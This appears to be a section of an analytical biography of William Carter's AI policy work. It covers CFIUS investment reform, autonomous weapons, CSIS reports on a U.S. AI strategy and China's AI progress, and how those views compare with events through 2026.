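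Carter nevertheless supported reform of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign investments for risks to national security. At the time it could review only deals that gave a foreign investor control of an American business. Carter wanted it to cover joint ventures and non-controlling investments too, because an investor can learn about a company's technology without controlling the company. He also wanted reviewers to consider resources such as data that could help China develop a threatening technology later. Where possible, he wanted CFIUS to let deals go ahead under conditions, such as keeping sensitive information from the investor.

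This is compatible with his opposition to broad restrictions, since CFIUS would stop only the most dangerous deals. But his objection about disguised money applies to CFIUS too, because reviewers cannot judge a deal properly if they don't know who is behind it. Cheng had a better answer. He imagined a Chinese-backed "Orange Venture Capital", based in New York or Delaware, that could buy into startups without looking foreign. He proposed a new body, perhaps inside the Securities and Exchange Commission, that would make such firms disclose their members and sources of money.

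Scharre also wanted CFIUS to cover smaller stakes, and suggested that the government keep a list of critical technologies and update it regularly. Cheng objected that officials would always have a reason to add to the list and never a reason to remove anything. Carter agreed with Cheng. He said that much of AI's military value comes from combining technologies that look harmless individually, so a list long enough to catch them could cripple the economy.

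Congress passed the CFIUS reform in August 2018. The new rules took effect in February 2020 and let CFIUS review non-controlling investments in businesses involved with critical technologies and infrastructure (Abrams, Egan and Baker 2020). Investors must notify the government of some deals involving critical technologies, and of deals in which a foreign government has a substantial interest (Congressional Research Service, *CFIUS*, 2020). The reform made the main change that Carter and Scharre had supported, though Congress was already considering the bill when they testified. Some feared that the wider reviews would hurt small companies that depend on foreign money, but the Congressional Research Service (2020) reported that the Treasury expected no significant effect on a substantial number of them.

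### Autonomous weapons

Lethal autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a human decision at the moment of use. In 2016, Defense Secretary Ash Carter said there would "never be true autonomy" in the use of force, because humans would stay involved. William Carter thought this position made sense for the technology of 2018, because fully autonomous weapons were far from ready for combat and people and machines worked better together than machines did alone.

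Carter wanted the Pentagon to invest in AI weapons, possibly including fully autonomous ones, because he thought Russia and China were unlikely to hold back. Their weapons, he argued, might one day analyze American tactics and adapt to them faster than any human could respond. For fully autonomous weapons, he proposed a policy of "not until they can outperform human/MI collaboration" instead of "never" (MI, for machine intelligence, was his term for AI). The weapons would also have to make ethically acceptable choices about when to fire.

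This standard is demanding, but Carter did not explain how anyone would test whether a weapon meets it. The military can measure whether a weapon hits its targets, but there is no agreed way to measure whether its choices are ethically acceptable. A weapon that does well in tests may still fail against an enemy who tries to fool it. Scharre warned the subcommittee that machine learning systems have their own vulnerabilities, and gave the example of someone tricking an automated luggage scanner into passing a bomb.

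His reasoning about rivals also makes the standard hard to keep. If Russia or China fielded autonomous weapons first, the United States would be under pressure to use its own before those weapons had met the ethical test. A permanent ban would face the same pressure. An international agreement could reduce it for every country, but Carter did not consider one in his testimony.

Other opponents believe a machine should never decide to kill a person, so they would reject Carter's standard even if a weapon could meet it. Carter treated the question as one of performance, so he had no direct answer to this objection. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, and United Nations talks ended on November 21, 2026, with only a pledge to hold further discussions aimed at new rules within two years, according to The News International's *'Killer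 robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026).

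## Reports on artificial intelligence in the United States and China

On March 1, 2018, less than two months after telling Congress that the country needed a national technology strategy, Carter helped launch CSIS's *A National Machine Intelligence Strategy for the United States*. The report proposed such a strategy for AI, which it compared to the space race. In September 2019 he followed it with a study of China's progress on its own AI plan, in which he argued that this progress did not have to come at the expense of the United States.

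### A strategy for "machine intelligence"

Carter produced the 2018 report with William Crumpler of CSIS and Emma Kinnucan, Josh Elliot and Kirsten Lloyd of Booz Allen Hamilton, a defense contractor that works in AI. CSIS credits them without saying who wrote the text and who contributed, though the press called Elliot a co-author. Booz Allen also paid for the report and stood to gain from more federal spending on AI. It was more closely involved in this report than BSA was in the encryption report, which BSA helped pay for but CSIS staff wrote.

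The report mostly avoids the term "artificial intelligence" in favor of "machine intelligence". In Defense One's *Needed* (2018), Elliot explained that "AI" often makes people think of killer robots and that the report was meant to tone down the hyperbole. He defined machine intelligence as machines helping humans with a specific task. The report defined it more broadly, as systems that perform "tasks normally requiring human intelligence", according to AIwire's *Report Calls for U.S. AI Strategy Based on Trust* (2018). That is close to an ordinary definition of AI, so the new name changed the tone more than the subject. Booz Allen also used the name for part of its business, where Elliot was director of machine intelligence and data science. By 2019 Carter was using the term "AI" in his writing.

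Elliot said the existing federal plan, from October 2016, had "kind of gone stale". China had since published its own strategy, and Canada, France and the United Kingdom had announced theirs. In an extract in ThePrint's *Artificial intelligence-based warfare is the new space race among nations*, Carter and his co-authors described the income and influence abroad that the United States drew from its technology sector as being at stake. The sector directly produced 7.5 percent of American GDP and more than 7 million jobs, and eight of the world's top ten technology companies were American.

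They expected the largest military change in command and control, where software might devise new strategies, anticipate an enemy's moves and coordinate scattered units faster than human commanders could. They also worried about small groups using cheap AI, such as an Adobe product that could imitate a person's voice from 10 minutes of recordings. Elliot had more modest expectations for the near future and thought the military should start with narrow, tedious analysis. The Pentagon's Project Maven was already doing this, using software to examine video that analysts had been watching for up to 11 hours at a time.

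The report repeated Carter's advice to Congress about long-term public funding for research. Elliot suggested a consortium of government and industry, with money from DARPA, DIUx and, for universities, the National Science Foundation. The report also called for more computer science education and for training in skills such as programming and building AI models. It recommended that the government release more of its data, with privacy protections, and called for standards to improve data quality. Elliot wanted lower barriers to entry for startups to help the market.

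Defense One called several of these proposals familiar, and officials from DARPA and other agencies were asking a House subcommittee for much the same things, so it is hard to trace any later policy to this report.

### Risk in the 2018 report

Carter and his co-authors wrote that "the apocalyptic warnings voiced by some in the tech community are overblown", but they expected new problems with privacy, algorithmic bias, safety and control. They wanted the government to lead the development of standards for safety, ethics and control, and to work with companies on ways to test and certify AI systems. They wanted industry to be a partner in building this framework, and thought people would lose trust in the technology without it.

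Most of their examples were recent. DeepMind, Google's AI lab, had been criticized in 2017 for mishandling British patients' records. Bots had interfered in elections, and trading algorithms had contributed to sudden stock market crashes. They also warned that using systems nobody can explain for medical diagnosis and credit scoring would create safety and legal risks.

Their dismissal of extreme risk was a common view at the time. JASON, a group of scientists that advises the Pentagon, also rejected the idea that AI threatened humanity, according to ITPro's *US scientists rule out AI as a threat to humanity*. But a government-sponsored study for Harvard's Belfer Center warned that AI could ultimately destroy humanity, according to The Washington Times (2017). The dismissal also fits poorly with the report's own military forecast. If machines make battlefield decisions faster than people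 can follow, keeping control of them is a serious problem even if they don't threaten humanity's survival.

### China's four goals

China's government published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017. The plan called for China to keep up with the world's most advanced AI by 2020, produce leading results by 2025 and lead the world by 2030. In *Smart Money on Chinese Advances in AI*, Carter and Crumpler (2019) measured progress toward four of the plan's goals: leading basic research, leading the development of AI products, building an industry that dominates world markets, and using AI to make traditional industries more productive. They collected public statistics, made four trips to China over 18 months, and interviewed researchers, investors, officials and executives in China and elsewhere. The table shows some of their main figures.

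| Goal | Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research | Papers accepted at AAAI, a major AI conference, 2018 | 265 | 268 |
| Basic research | SCImago citation rating, 2018 | 236 | 465 |
| Products | Share of the world's AI patent applications | 37.1% | 24.8% |
| Products | Patents kept up for more than five years | 37% | 85.6% |
| Industry | Money raised by AI startups, 2017 | $4.9 billion | $4.4 billion |
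| Industry | Foreign share of visitors to Baidu and Google | under 7% | 73% |
| Traditional industries | Spending on software by business and government, 2018 forecast | $23 billion | $295 billion |
| Traditional industries | Company computing work on public clouds, forecast for end of 2020 | 29% | 45% |

Chinese researchers in artificial intelligence published as much as Americans, but other scientists cited their work less. The gap was smaller in five newer areas of machine learning, where Chinese researchers had 26 highly cited papers from 2016 to 2018 and Americans had 29. China had more trouble keeping its best researchers. A quarter of the authors at the 2018 NeurIPS conference, one of the most important in the field, came from China, but fewer than a third of those still worked or studied there.

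Many Chinese patents seem to have had little value, since their owners soon let them lapse. Baidu's self-driving cars had covered just over a million miles in total, while those of Waymo, Google's sister company, were covering that distance every month. Chinese companies ran some of the world's largest facial recognition systems, but interviewees, including Chinese ones, generally thought American companies had better technology. Many Chinese firms claimed to lead the world and privately told Carter and Crumpler that their Chinese competitors did not.

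China's lead in startup funding was brief. In the first half of 2018, private investment in Chinese startups fell to less than a third of the American level, and more than 90 percent of those with funding were losing money. China's big internet companies had enormous amounts of data about Chinese users but very little about anyone else, which made it hard to build products for other countries.

Carter and Crumpler thought traditional industry was perhaps the most important part of the plan, because they expected factories, banks and public services to account for most of AI's value. It was also where China was weakest. Many companies had barely begun to computerize, and some still relied on pirated software or extra workers. One index ranked China 93rd of 122 countries for access to government data. Strict limits on detailed maps held back self-driving cars. Officials often manipulated statistics,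 so an AI system trained on them would repeat the errors.

### Misconceptions and advice

Carter and Crumpler wanted to correct the American belief that Beijing ran the AI industry through old-fashioned central planning. They argued that companies such as Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent had developed outside state ownership, and that the national plan set out the government's priorities without directing the companies' work. Ministries ran competing programs, and city governments provided much of the public money. They relied heavily on Chinese officials and technologists, who had reason to make the industry look independent. The scale of local subsidies, which the report documents, suggests that the state had more influence than these sources admitted.

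They also argued that one country's gain in AI need not be the other's loss. More than a third of graduate students in American computer science programs came from China, and companies from both countries had research labs in the other. They thought the United States should oppose theft of intellectual property and protect unique technology with direct military uses, but otherwise stay open. They warned that visa restrictions might do more than any Chinese program to bring Chinese researchers home.

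The report mainly advised the United States to do more itself. It endorsed President Trump's February 2019 executive order on AI, which covered research, infrastructure, the workforce, international cooperation and governance, but said the government had done little to carry it out. It put federal spending on AI at $3 billion to $5 billion at best, or about 0.1 percent of the budget. It compared this with pledges by Chinese cities, some of them spread over 10 years, so the comparison is no more reliable than the one in Carter's testimony. The report also called for immigration, education, export and data policies that supported the government's stated goals.

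In the 2019 report, Carter and Crumpler wrote that "perhaps the greatest risk to the U.S. AI ecosystem is public fear." They criticized tight limits on testing self-driving cars and cited San Francisco's ban on facial recognition by city agencies as an example of excessive caution. They still wanted rules that managed real risks, but they did not repeat the 2018 report's call for testing and certification, and so gave less detail about how to earn the public trust that both reports described as essential.

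Each report's emphasis suited its sponsors. A defense contractor paid for the one that stressed strategic competition. The 2019 report was part of a CSIS series with general support from Microsoft, the Semiconductor Industry Association, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Japan's trade promotion agency and two foundations. Microsoft had an AI research center in China, and trade restrictions would hurt many chip companies. But Carter had already defended Chinese students and investment in his January 2018 testimony, so he probably did not get that view from the sponsors.

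### Chinese and American AI in 2026

Carter and Crumpler thought China was unlikely to reach parity with the United States by 2020 but could lead by 2030. They expected China to keep progressing, and it has. Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm, found that Chinese models trailed American ones in performance by 6 percent in June 2026, down from 9 percent in May and an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October the gap was around 3 percent, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in China Daily, a state newspaper with an interest in reporting good news about China.

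The American lead looks more secure when measured in months. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, a Mozilla report put China's open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, four months behind the best American models and said they were far cheaper to use. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported that the lag could grow to nine months. He cited American export controls, the state of China's own chip technology, and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's output. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China was "trailing substantially" in a clip that Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race* played in June. These assessments conflict less than they seem to, since a difference of a few percent on a test can take months of work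 to close.

Computing power is now one of the main constraints on Chinese AI. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, testified to a House committee in April 2026 that export controls and a shortage of capital limited Chinese developers. Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI in three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025 alone. Carter and Crumpler concentrated on talent, data and business software and said little about advanced chips. They also gave too much weight to the lack of foreign data, at least for language models. In 2026 a model from the Chinese company Zhipu topped a global ranking for agentic coding, in which AI carries out programming tasks by itself.

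Their emphasis on traditional industry has held up better. According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chinese policymakers and companies now concentrate on efficient models, wide adoption and AI in the physical world. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* similarly noted that AI+, China's most comprehensive national blueprint, focuses on spreading AI through the economy and does not mention human-level AI or superintelligence.

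Transformer was much more critical of the 2018 work. It traced the American fear of losing an AI race to 2017 and cited a sponsored article in The Atlantic by Booz Allen and CSIS that described the United States as "at the precipice of another defining moment in history". CSIS used almost the same words to announce the 2018 report. Transformer argued that companies later used the race to win contracts and resist regulation, and that the race made cooperation with China harder. Transformer has its own point of view, as its main funder, Coefficient Giving, works on catastrophic risks. The criticism fits the 2018 report's comparison with the space race but not the 2019 report. The critics Transformer quoted included Samm Sacks, who had worked with Carter in the Technology Policy Program.

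### Later American strategies

Several later plans contain ideas like Carter's, though none is known to have drawn on his reports. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had asked for a strategy, published *The Final Report*. According to Transformer, the commission wanted more federal research money, a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI and closer ties with commercial developers. It also wanted tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment, a more restrictive approach than Carter's.

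The closest match is the White House's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update*, which called for shared public datasets, standards and benchmarks for evaluating AI, and a better understanding of what the research workforce needed. All three correspond to proposals in the 2018 report. But the Biden administration had also imposed broad export controls on advanced chips in October 2022, and slowing China had become a central aim of its AI policy, a priority Carter and Crumpler had warned against.

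President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 aimed for "global dominance" through wide use of American technology. It called for faster construction of AI infrastructure, fewer regulatory barriers and more government purchases of AI. The plan partly matched Carter's wish for wider adoption and open markets, but gave government a smaller role in controlling risk than he had proposed in 2018. Four months later, in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, Mazarr and Agachi (2025) of the RAND Corporation were still discussing how the country should design a national AI strategy.

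### Testing and outside audits

The largest developers are only now coming close to putting the 2018 proposal for testing and certification into practice. In September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

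Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies agreed in December to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month and set January dates for control standards and board reviews. The auditors will therefore be hired before the standards are ready. The companies joined the accord voluntarily and will hire their own auditors. Carter and his co-authors had wanted the government to lead on standards and help develop a way of certifying systems, which would give the public clearer assurance. Carter's employer is now one of the companies that must find an auditor. He had publicly supported outside assurance for AI agents the year before.

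### Extreme risk

By 2026, apocalyptic warnings about AI were harder to attribute to a few people in the technology world. Transformer, which was skeptical of the race with China, noted that AI companies were predicting rapid and possibly transformative advances and giving serious warnings about misuse and loss of control. Some scientists wanted the United States and China to work together on a system to oversee the most advanced models. Matt Sheehan and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment wrote that AI itself was winning the race and that "we're nowhere near ready for what it will bring". ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reported that both governments had expressed concern about the risks.

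Others still take a view closer to Carter's in 2018. White House adviser Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any intellectual task a person can) "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". The investor Marc Andreessen has argued that the greatest risk of AI is that China will use it to dominate the world. Krishnan objects mainly to the timing. If he is right, there is more time to prepare, but the warnings could still prove correct later. Andreessen's firm has campaigned against AI safety regulation, so he has an interest in the debate. AI developers do too, since warnings about how powerful AI will become can help attract investment.

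The 2018 report's argument for standards and testing does not depend on whether AI poses extreme risks, but the answer affects what the tests should cover. An auditor who checks only for privacy violations and biased decisions could approve a system without testing whether its developers can keep it under control.
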